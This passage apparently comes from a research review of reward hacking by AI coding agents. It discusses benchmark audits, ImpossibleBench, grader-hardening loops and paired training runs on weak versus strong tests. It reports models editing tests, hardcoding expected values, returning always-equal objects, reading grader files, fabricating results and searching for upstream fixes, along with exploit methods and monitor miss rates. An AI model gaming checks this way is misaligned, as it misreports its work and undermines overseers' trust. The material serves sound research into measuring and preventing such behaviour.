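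Two of the rejected attempts, both by GPT-5.6, show how hard it can be to tell an accident from an exploit. One task was to keep track of the image files for music albums. GPT-5.6's program collected the filenames but never created the database column to store them. The benchmark's only test checked just the collecting, although the project's own tests would have exposed the error. The other program was supposed to report how many of a reader's notes it couldn't move because of conflicts, but GPT-5.6 made it always report one, which was the number of conflicts in the benchmark's test. This looks like hardcoding, but the instructions also mentioned "one failure", and Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent.

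Yao and colleagues also had to decide how to treat requirements that the instructions only implied. If most models met such a requirement, the researchers expected the others to meet it too, and if most skipped it, they blamed the instructions. The rule is reasonable, but they acknowledge that models could all skip a clear requirement because training never rewarded them for meeting it.

Rajan also audited passing patches on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan had left out tasks that were already fixed. But much of the difference between 0.9% and 43.5% is probably due to how much evidence each audit required to count a patch as wrong. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models, without seeing each other's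 verdicts, agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of the 47, called 20 harmless and was unsure about 15.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted tasks, as Rajan did in the main audit. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders, and found hacks on 323 (16%). A model judge separated hacks from honest solutions. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 environments with a reported hack and found no mistakes.

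The highest figures come from flaws that affect every task in a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code and construct an exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a nine-line configuration file that rewrote the result of every test. Rajan's 22.4% is for the same benchmark, but BenchJack attacked the program that runs the tests, so its score did not depend on how good the tests were.

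### Tests that reject correct work

Tests also commonly reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't call for. For example, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

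OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it identified make up about 16% of the full 500. Wang and colleagues reverse this result when they cite it, saying that over half of the sampled tasks could accept incorrect solutions.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Weak tests were a minority of the problems. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and a review that relied on AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

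Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, using 23 engineers who spent 404 hours on the work. The main fault in 403 of the 480 could make correct work fail. The main fault was weak tests in only 34, and the engineers removed 33 of those. Yet when Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, once with the tests visible and once without, it hacked 23 of them. The engineers had looked for tests that failed to cover the change, while Sonnet 5.5 searched for any wrong patch that would pass. Even tests that cover the change can accept a patch that just looks up the expected answers in a table.

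### From hackable tasks to hacking in training

The percentage of hackable tasks shows that an environment can reward wrong solutions, and the exploits behind it show which tasks to repair. The percentage doesn't show how often training would reward wrong solutions, because that also depends on the model. In their runs, Lyu and colleagues found that neither a judge's acceptance rate nor a model's starting rate was enough to predict which exploit would take hold.

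Suppose 578 of 1,000 tasks are hackable and a model solves 500 of the 1,000 honestly. If it successfully hacks 1% of the hackable tasks, hacks make up about 1% of its rewards. If it successfully hacks 20% of them, hacks make up about 19%, even though the number of hackable tasks is the same. Some hacks may also be too obscure for a model to find. On one task, which involved writing fast code for a graphics chip, Zhong and colleagues gave attackers the grader's code, and two of them thought of slowing down the reference program that the grader timed for comparison. No attacker found this trick in 49 attempts without the grader's code.

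Models differ greatly in how often they exploit the same benchmark. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed passing attempts and counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had chosen to do so, and that the bypass was relevant to its grade. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, they found violations on 73% of the tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The figures were 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Model judges made these decisions, though they matched the human verdict in all 31 cases on which two human reviewers agreed. The models didn't all have the same access to the network and to the projects' history, so some may have had fewer opportunities to exploit the benchmark. Even so, the share of hackable tasks alone would not have predicted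 such a wide range.

Rates from training data, such as the 6.9% for SWE-smith, come closer to measuring how often training rewards wrong solutions, because they count rewards that tests actually gave. But each rate describes one agent at one time. Reinforcement learning could make a model try harder to pass the same tests, which could earn it many more false rewards.

A low hackable percentage can also be misleading. If a task's tests reject every correct fix and the attacker finds no way around them, an audit like Rajan's counts the task as not hackable. But a model trained on that task could earn reward only through an exploit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version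 of Django.

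## What happens to hacking when the environment changes and the model does not

If flaws in environments cause hacking, a model should hack more often where hacks are easier or honest success is harder. Researchers can check this without training a model, by giving one model two versions of a task and counting its hacks in each. Comparisons between existing benchmarks are only suggestive. Luo and colleagues mention that METR recorded reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on one suite and 0.7% on another, possibly because o3 could see more of the scoring code in the first, but the suites' different tasks could also explain the gap. Better experiments change only the tests, the instructions or the model's access to files.

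### Tasks that only a hack can pass

For ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing coding tasks. The model made a one-off version of each task, in which one expected value is wrong, and a conflicting version, in which an added test contradicts an existing one. One task, for example, is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the expected value in the one-off version is three.

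A program that follows the task description fails both versions. The models were also told to leave the tests alone, and to stop if they found a faulty one rather than fit their code to it. A model that passes has disobeyed, so its pass rate is the share of all tasks on which it hacked. Researchers therefore don't have to identify hacks from the records of the runs, which is hard to automate. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review records of successful cheating on the benchmark's bug-fixing tasks, these monitors caught only 42 to 65% of it.

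The benchmark contains 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. For the bug fixes, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the gold patch and on a patch that changed nothing, and discarded the alteration if either patch passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench problems this way because they had no reference solutions for them.

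Even so, not every pass is a hack. In one task from the Astropy project, the original test expects an error message to contain the name "random_attr", and the added test expects the message from the same line of code to contain "prop". A message that mentions both names would pass both tests, and a programmer might write one without meaning to cheat. Other tasks may hide hacks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reused the bug-fixing tasks in 2026 and dropped 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken. If a broken file can't run, a program that special-cases the altered value still fails, so the original hack rates may be too low for models that cheat in that way.

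Zhong and colleagues tested models that were current in 2025. These are the rates for three of them on the 349 bug fixes:

| Model | One changed test | Conflicting tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

With 349 tasks, sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the models can't be ranked on the conflicting tests. On the one-off tasks, the difference between GPT-5 and o3 is far too large to be due to chance.

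GPT-5 hacked only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%). It was 26 times as likely to hack when it faced the same kind of false test in a bug-fixing task. This may be partly because it had a shell and a text editor in the bug-fixing runs but could only submit code in the LiveCodeBench runs. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models more tools usually increased hacking, even on the LiveCodeBench problems.

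The models also differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting bug-fix tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, counted how often a test had called their code, and returned objects that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared them with. A change to the environment that stops one model from cheating may therefore do little to stop another.

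### Instructions, access and permission to give up

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest, described above, told it to stop at a faulty test. GPT-5 hacked as many as 92% of the problems with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly change how many of the original problems the models solved.

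A model that special-cases a false test under the loosest prompt is obeying one instruction and breaking another, so it is debatable how strongly its hack rate indicates a tendency to cheat. But GPT-5 and o3 still hacked more than 85% of the problems under the second prompt, which called only for a function that follows the specification and didn't mention that the tests should pass. They seem to have treated passing the tests as the goal unless the prompt ruled it out. On the bug fixes, where the model had more freedom, the prompt's wording had less effect. Loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

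Changing access to the tests had larger effects. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the hack rate on the bug fixes fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. Models could still use special-casing and the trick objects.

The near-zero rate with hidden tests is weak evidence of good behavior. A model without access to the tests can't detect that one of them is false, and it has no expected value to hardcode. Most of the few programs that passed happened to be flexible enough to satisfy an unexpected test.

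Letting models give up is a more revealing change because it leaves them just as able to cheat. In the standard setup, the prompt told models to stop if they found a faulty test, but the software around the model kept reporting failures and asking for another submission, up to ten times. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average hack rate across all models on the conflicting bug fixes from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then let the model end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's hack rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although both could still edit the tests. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

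This is good evidence for a version of the incentive view at test time. GPT-5 had the same weights and the same opportunities in both conditions, but it mostly stopped hacking once it had another way to finish. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 4.1 showed only a small change.

### Newer models still respond to the environment

Anthropic has run its own tests with impossible tasks, which *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings, reports for two 2026 models. The rates come from different problems and can't be compared with the ImpossibleBench scores:

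| Tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Neutral | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Discourages hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Discourages hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The discouraging prompt reduced hacking in three of the four comparisons. On computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the prompt than without it. This may be chance, or the wording may have made the hack more noticeable.

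*ProgramBench* (2026), a set of 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild a program from scratch, tested models with a real opportunity to cheat rather than an impossible task. In one experiment, it gave them internet access while the prompt still forbade cheating. A majority of nine model judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly because the models had looked up the source code. These rates are uncertain, since the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks. But the prohibition clearly prevented less cheating than removing internet access would have.

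*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the problem of disagreeing judges by building openings for hacking into text-based games so that software can detect their use. It tested five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus. In most combinations of model and game, hacking increased steadily as the game got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not end it, and prompts that put the model under stress made little difference.

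The same experiments also gave models a memory that lasted from one game to the next. Once a model had started hacking, it tended to do so again. The weights never changed, although the repetition resembles a learned habit. The model was reacting to a record of its own earlier behavior, which clearing the memory would remove.

The link with difficulty is compatible with ImpossibleBench, even though models there hacked more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. Honest work fails on an impossible task however easy the original was, so the original's difficulty can't make honest work any less attractive. It can still make hacking harder, because a model may need to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat its tests. To find out whether models hack because honest work is hard, researchers need solvable tasks that vary in difficulty while the hack stays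 equally easy.

### Closing the openings in a benchmark with honest solutions

Thaman designed the Reward Hacking Benchmark for this kind of comparison. Its main tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each has six steps, which a model can attempt separately or in chains where later steps use the results of earlier ones. The model works in a sandbox without network access and has 15 minutes per task. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring.

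Thaman says that the openings imitate common practice and none are planted. The model can read the scripts that check its work, and files with useful answers are stored beside the input data. In one task, the model has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the task folder, found the grader's index, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

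Software classifies each run from its log, using fixed rules about which files the model read, wrote or forged. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no hacks, but that result is consistent with hacks in up to about 6% of all unflagged runs. Since the benchmark's overall hack rate is also about 6%, the rules could be missing a substantial share of the hacking.

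Across 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, four hardening measures reduced hacking as follows:

| Change to the environment | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Unpredictable filenames or codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Checks that the model really performed each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict reading of the output | 3.8% |
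| All four | 0.8% |

The individual reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the baseline rate, so the measures must prevent some of the same hacks. If each measure removed the same proportion of the remaining hacks as it does alone, all four together would lower the rate to 1.3%. The measured rate is slightly lower, at 0.8%, perhaps because a model blocked from one exploit will often use another if it can.

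Task success barely changed, at 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after. This is only weak evidence that the models had never needed to hack. The final grader recomputes the results outside the sandbox and already fails fabrications like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy figures, so losing those hacks couldn't lower the score. Hacks that copy a correct answer are better evidence of whether the models needed to hack. When Thaman removed the grader's index from the log task, o3 solved it honestly.

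### How precise the hardening result is

Each model attempted 10 instances from each of the four families and 35 chains. The published confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored items per model, which matches 40 instances of six steps each plus 35 chains. A model with no hacks in 275 items could have a true rate as high as 1.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked in 13.9% of items, with a confidence interval of 10.0% to 18.5%. The sample is large enough to separate models that hack often from those that rarely do, but not to rank models whose rates differ by one or two percentage points.

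Pooling all 13 models gives about 3,600 items in each condition and a much narrower interval for the effect of hardening, a fall of 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points. The interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every item as independent, although steps from one instance share the same data and one model's attempts tend to resemble each other. Even so, the fall from 6.5% to 0.8% is too large for this to reverse the conclusion.

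The 6.5% baseline is harder to explain. The 13 models' individual hack rates average only 4.6%, and the paper doesn't account for the difference. A larger share of difficult tasks in the hardening experiment probably isn't the cause, because it should also have lowered task success. The baseline success rate was 83.2%, nearly the same as the 83.1% average of the models' individual rates. If the true starting point were 4.6%, hardening would have removed about 83% of the hacks instead of 88%.

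### Making honest work more expensive

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, awkward inputs and extra hidden checks. Successful honest attempts took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. According to Thaman, the available exploits were the same.

All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions of the tasks. The average rate doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had no recorded hacks on the standard tasks, reached 1.2%. An increase that small in a single model could easily be chance. The increase across all 13 models is stronger evidence, but they all faced the same kinds of tasks, so one badly designed set of hard tasks could have raised every rate.

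This is almost a pure case of what the incentive view predicts, since the models and the exploits stayed the same while honest work took more effort. However, the harder versions also contain more decoys, which are extra files placed near the task, and Thaman lists decoys among the things a model might exploit when describing the limits on file access. If reading them counts as a hack, the harder tasks offered more ways to hack as well as more reasons to. A cleaner experiment would make the honest work longer and leave every other file unchanged.

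Long chains had a similar effect. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and jumped at five, the first length that includes a step the model can't check for itself because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that models are more drawn to shortcuts when they can't tell whether their honest work is good enough. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, and the average hack rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65. The length at which hacking jumps is therefore much less certain than the hardening result.

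### Attackers with orders to cheat

The models in these experiments were free to work honestly. Ordering a model to cheat measures how many exploitable flaws an environment has, but not how likely the model is to look for them on its own.

In the audit of command-line tasks by Zhong and colleagues, attackers with such orders found hacks on 323 of 1,968 tasks. Zeng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same members, later reported 409 of 1,860. Both papers describe 4,848 passing attempts, of which a model judge classified 3,632 as hacks, so the difference seems to come from how they counted tasks, not from new attacks. For the widely used benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Neither paper explains this increase, so the share of hackable tasks in that benchmark is quite uncertain.

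Zhong and colleagues developed a loop with three models to repair such tasks. A hacker, which can read the grader's code, gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The loop repeats with the repaired grader until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. Fixers working on different tasks can share repairs to common parts of the grading software.

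The solver was essential. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by checking repairs against a fixed reference solution instead of using the solver. The repaired grader stopped every attack in their test, including those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had succeeded in 76% of its attacks on the original. But it also rejected every honest program, because the fixer had blocked a standard function for loading custom code. The task's instructions recommended this function, but the reference solution didn't use it. After Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer its mistakes, it relaxed two of the defenses. The grader then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest programs, the same share as before hardening, and still stopped every attack.

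On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where a model acted as the solver, Gemini's success at cheating fell from 39% to 17%, but its success at honest work also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task to debug a statistical program, the fixer blocked a fake result by comparing part of the calculation with a reference, but this check also rejected legitimate fixes that used a slightly different formula. Some loopholes can't be closed by changing the grader. For example, in one task the model must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the sandbox the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

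If a repaired grader rejects all honest work, the task becomes impossible, so reports on hardening a grader should always include the pass rate for honest solutions.

### Hardening against a stronger attacker

A lab needs its environments to resist hacking by the next model as well as the current one. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can make environments resistant to stronger ones. They first moved the grader to a separate sandbox and copied over only the files that the task was supposed to produce. GPT-5.6 Luna then acted as both hacker and fixer in a loop. Each proposed repair had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions and let a fresh solver succeed. Stronger models then attacked the repaired environments.

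These are the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition:

| What Opus 5 was asked to do | Original | After moving the grader | Fully hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat, with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat, with the grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
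| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Moving the grader accounted for more than half of the reduction in successful attacks by an attacker without hints, but it made almost no difference against one that could read the grader's code. Even after full hardening, the attacker that could read the code succeeded in most attempts. The 12.1% therefore depends on the grader's code staying secret. A model in training doesn't normally see this code, but it makes many more than three attempts at a task and learns from its scores, so it might gradually work out some of what the code contains.

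One task shows why a single round of repairs is rarely enough. The task is to fix a bug in Astropy, and at first the hacker replaced the tests. The fixer restricted which files reached the grader and added its own tests. The hacker then disabled the library function that those tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a replacement, the hacker's code found and overwrote it while the tests were running, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. In further attacks, the hacker invented answers, skipped tests and ended the program early. With the grader's code visible, Opus 5 failed in all three of its attacks on the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a batch of attacks on the starting version.

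Replaying a known exploit is also a poor test of whether a repair works. Luo and colleagues removed a fix from the stored history of a SWE-Bench Pro task, and the recorded command for retrieving it failed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they deleted the copy, none of the new attempts reached the protected material and one passed honestly. In another of their repaired tasks, three models had been downloading a description of an industrial robot that they were meant to reconstruct. Without a network connection, Claude Fable 5 passed one of its three attempts and the other models passed none, so their earlier scores were very weak evidence of whether they could do the work.

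### Trying to hack and succeeding

The rate of successful hacks is the share of attempts in which the model tries to hack, multiplied by the share of those tries that work. In Zeng and colleagues' attacks, the instructions keep the first share near 100%, so the rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1% almost entirely because fewer tries worked. The escape option in ImpossibleBench left the hacks as easy as before, but GPT-5 tried them less. Thaman's hardening probably lowered both shares, because the rules count certain forbidden acts as hacks even if they earn nothing, but the model could no longer read a folder that had been removed.

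A large fall in successful hacks can hide an unchanged tendency to try. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next looked for the fix about as often as before but succeeded less than half as often.

At test time, locked files and separate graders make hacks fail, while clear instructions, tasks that are easier to complete honestly, and permission to give up make some models less likely to try them. This supports the incentive view's first prediction and is useful to anyone who deploys these models.

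Stopping a hack by changing the environment doesn't show where the tendency to hack came from. Every model in these experiments had finished training, and its weights were the same before and after the change. Removing the grader's index would stop o3 from copying it whether o3 had learned to do so in flawed training environments that rewarded similar shortcuts or had picked up the habit from human-written text. In both cases, o3 would presumably copy the identifiers again if the index were restored.

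The tests also don't show what a model would learn from training in a hardened environment. Suppose a training run makes 25,000 attempts per step at tasks like Zeng and colleagues', and the model tries to cheat in 1% of them, succeeding as often as Opus 5 did. The original graders would reward about 175 hacks per step, and the hardened ones about 30. Training could still reinforce those 30, or the 220 failed attempts could teach the model that cheating is rarely rewarded. Researchers have to update the model's weights to find out which happens.

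## Training the same model on leaky and on repaired tests

The most direct way to learn how weak tests affect training is to train two copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the tests. Rajan had called for this experiment in the audit, and Zhang ran it in July 2026 on MBPP's short Python problems. Some of the results are preregistered, meaning Zhang fixed the analysis before the data existed. The others are exploratory, meaning Zhang chose the analysis after seeing data, so they are more likely to be due to chance.

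### Two graders for the same 250 tasks

In the main experiment, Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks. The first copy's reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task. For the second copy, Zhang replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per task from an extension called MBPP+ and kept everything else identical. Zhang trained each copy for 400 steps with five random seeds, then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

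A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is suspect, but it may still be correct because the extra tests also have faults. Before training, Zhang had the base model write 16 programs for each task and measured the task's leakiness, which is the share of suspect programs among those that passed the original tests. After training, both copies attempted 292 tasks they hadn't trained on, and Zhang scored the results with the extra tests.

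### What the preregistered analyses found

The copies trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on the unseen tasks. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

That bound rules out a large loss only in a setting where training did little for either copy. Both improved by 2 to 3 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval+, a second set of short problems. The overall gain was therefore about 2 points, and a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third of it.

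Tasks that were leakier before training tended to have a higher share of suspect programs among those rewarded during training. Zhang found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the two measures, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 tasks that looked leaky beforehand, 45.9% of rewarded programs were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all the suspect programs came from 18 tasks, so a developer who samples the base model before training can find the source of most of the false reward with little effort.

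The suspect share of rewarded programs did not grow during training. For Qwen it was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be chance. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. Zhang then preregistered runs of 800 steps with the two smaller models, and none of the 12 runs met the criteria for growth. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a fairly small rise, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

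### What the false reward paid for

The remaining analyses are exploratory. Zhang examined all 2,821 suspect programs from the Qwen runs and concluded that 47.6% contained real bugs, with a confidence interval of 36% to 61%. The first estimate was 68.8%, but it fell as the review exposed more faults in the extra tests. One task, for example, is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution behind the extra tests has a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1, and a correct program fails.

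The other two models gave broadly similar results, although Zhang checked the Llama programs least thoroughly:

| Measure | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of leakiness with suspect share | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Suspect share on leaky tasks minus share on other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Suspect programs with real bugs | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

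If about 15% of Qwen's rewarded programs were suspect and half of those had real bugs, only about 7% of its rewards went to wrong programs. The extra tests also rejected some correct programs, so the experiment compared two imperfect graders. Replacing the original tests with better ones might have made more difference.

Zhang also checked whether training on the leaky tests hurt performance on the 47 unseen MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky. The Qwen copies trained on the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher on these tasks than the copies trained on the original tests. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the difference went the other way for DeepSeek, so the gap may well be noise.

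### The same errors before training

To find out whether training had created the wrong programs, Zhang sampled all three base models on 11 tasks that persistently produced suspect programs. Each task had a characteristic output, and Zhang compared how often it appeared among suspect programs before and after training. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common before training as after. Other ways of combining the three models' results put the count at 7 or 10 tasks.

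Zhang's own audit attributes most of the failures in five of those 11 tasks to the extra tests, so those tasks are poor examples of errors by the model. The pattern still holds on five of the remaining six.

The buggy programs also showed no sign of a learned trick. On the task that produced the most suspect programs, the 55 programs with real bugs all differed from one another. A search of the suspect programs from all three models found no active exploits.

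This is close to what the selection view predicts. As in the filter result, the original tests accepted errors the model was already making, and training made both correct and incorrect accepted answers more common.

However, the reward did sometimes favor errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was suspect, so they received all the positive reinforcement. Those groups could have made the errors more common, but the runs may have been too short. Zhang's totals imply 16 attempts per step, or two tasks with eight attempts each. A run of 400 steps would then visit each of the 250 tasks about three times, leaving little chance to reinforce a mistake that works on only one task.

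### Why the result may not carry over

By the same arithmetic, a whole run contains 6,400 attempts, about a quarter of the number in a single step of Xiaomi's training. An exploit that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts has less than an even chance of appearing during a run. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and each answer had to fit in 640 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Both conditions are unlike those for training an agent that works for hours in a software project.

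The kind of false positive probably matters more than the size of the model. Wu and Tang's models were not much larger than Zhang's and also wrote short programs, yet both learned to hack on most problems when they could rewrite the test function. Rewriting the test function works on every problem, unlike a wrong formula that passes three weak tests.

Zhang's main outcome was also the ability to write correct programs, not the tendency to hack. A model could keep that ability while becoming much more willing to edit a test file. These runs produced no active exploits, so they can't show whether the extra tests would have prevented any.

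### Stronger tests for real software bugs

A second paired experiment found a larger benefit from repairing weak tests. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in real software projects. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B first wrote plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks and ran each task's tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), the agent found a wrong patch that earned full reward.

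Some of these tests checked almost nothing. One bug report concerned a function in the Pillow image library that should invert the colors of a black-and-white image. The only test that determined the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Another project's test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which accepts any non-empty list. It looks as if it requires exactly one item, but Python treats the second argument as an error message.

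The agent then strengthened the tests without changing the bug reports or the reference fixes. It could add only requirements that followed from the bug report or the project's established behavior, and the reference fix still had to pass the new tests. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 4,889 of these tasks with the original tests and another copy on the same tasks with the stronger tests.

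The copy trained on stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison. It solved 59.1% of the problems after 200 steps, while the other copy never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. But it appeared to learn less from its training tasks. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of them in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 40.9% for the copy trained on the original tests. Some of the second copy's apparent successes were probably wrong patches that the original tests accepted, which is a good reason not to judge an environment by how fast reward rises.

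Most of the paper's comparisons use one run per condition, and Liu and colleagues describe differences of 1.3 and 2.2 points between other training choices as near the noise level. A lead of at least 3.6 points is more convincing, but repeated runs would help. They also permanently removed a task from training once the model had passed its tests in all eight attempts. Weak tests could therefore end practice on a bug before the model had learned to fix it. Some of the benefit may come from the extra practice that stronger tests allowed, rather than from no longer rewarding wrong patches.

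Liu and colleagues' experiment differs from Zhang's in several ways that could explain its larger effect. The model was bigger, the tasks were longer, and every task had tests known to accept a wrong patch, whereas fewer than a third of Zhang's looked leaky. Like Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured ability, and they did not identify which shortcuts the trained models used. Their result therefore shows that weak tests can waste training, but not that models learn to cheat from them.

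They also compared 7,500 tasks that had passed a fuller review with 7,500 that had failed it, though the second set included some tasks from one collection that hadn't failed. The set that passed again produced the better model. In that review, they rejected tests that were too strict as well as tests that were too weak, and they rewrote some bug reports to state what the tests required. The comparison therefore supports checking environments in general, but it can't isolate the effect of false positives.

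### An exploit that training did amplify

Liu and colleagues saw exploitation grow much faster when the loophole was the project's own commit history. They normally delete all later commits so that an agent can't look up the real fix, but one run with a nine-billion-parameter model lacked this protection. The share of attempts that used a command reaching past the assigned version of the code rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

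Attempts that used such commands earned 0.30 more reward on average, whereas in Zhang's experiment the wrong program and the correct one earned the same. When a hack passes more reliably than honest work, selection for reward makes it more common. The same few commands also work on many tasks. The model was already searching the history occasionally at step 10, so the run doesn't show that training created the behavior, but training made it nearly universal.

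The figure counts searches, some of which may not have found a fix. Liu and colleagues also don't report a matching run with the history removed that tracks the same commands. Their protection now includes a check that no references to later versions remain, because the deletion can fail without an error message. An earlier run had completed 240 steps before this check revealed that the protection was missing.

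### What developers report after repairing their environments

Developers of large models have repaired far more environments than these experiments covered, but they usually change several things at once. For MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks, Xiaomi removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a fix, deleted later commits, and cut off network access. In earlier experiments, its agents had found other people's fixes in many ways. One agent, asked to repair a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, downloaded the latest version to read the corrected code.

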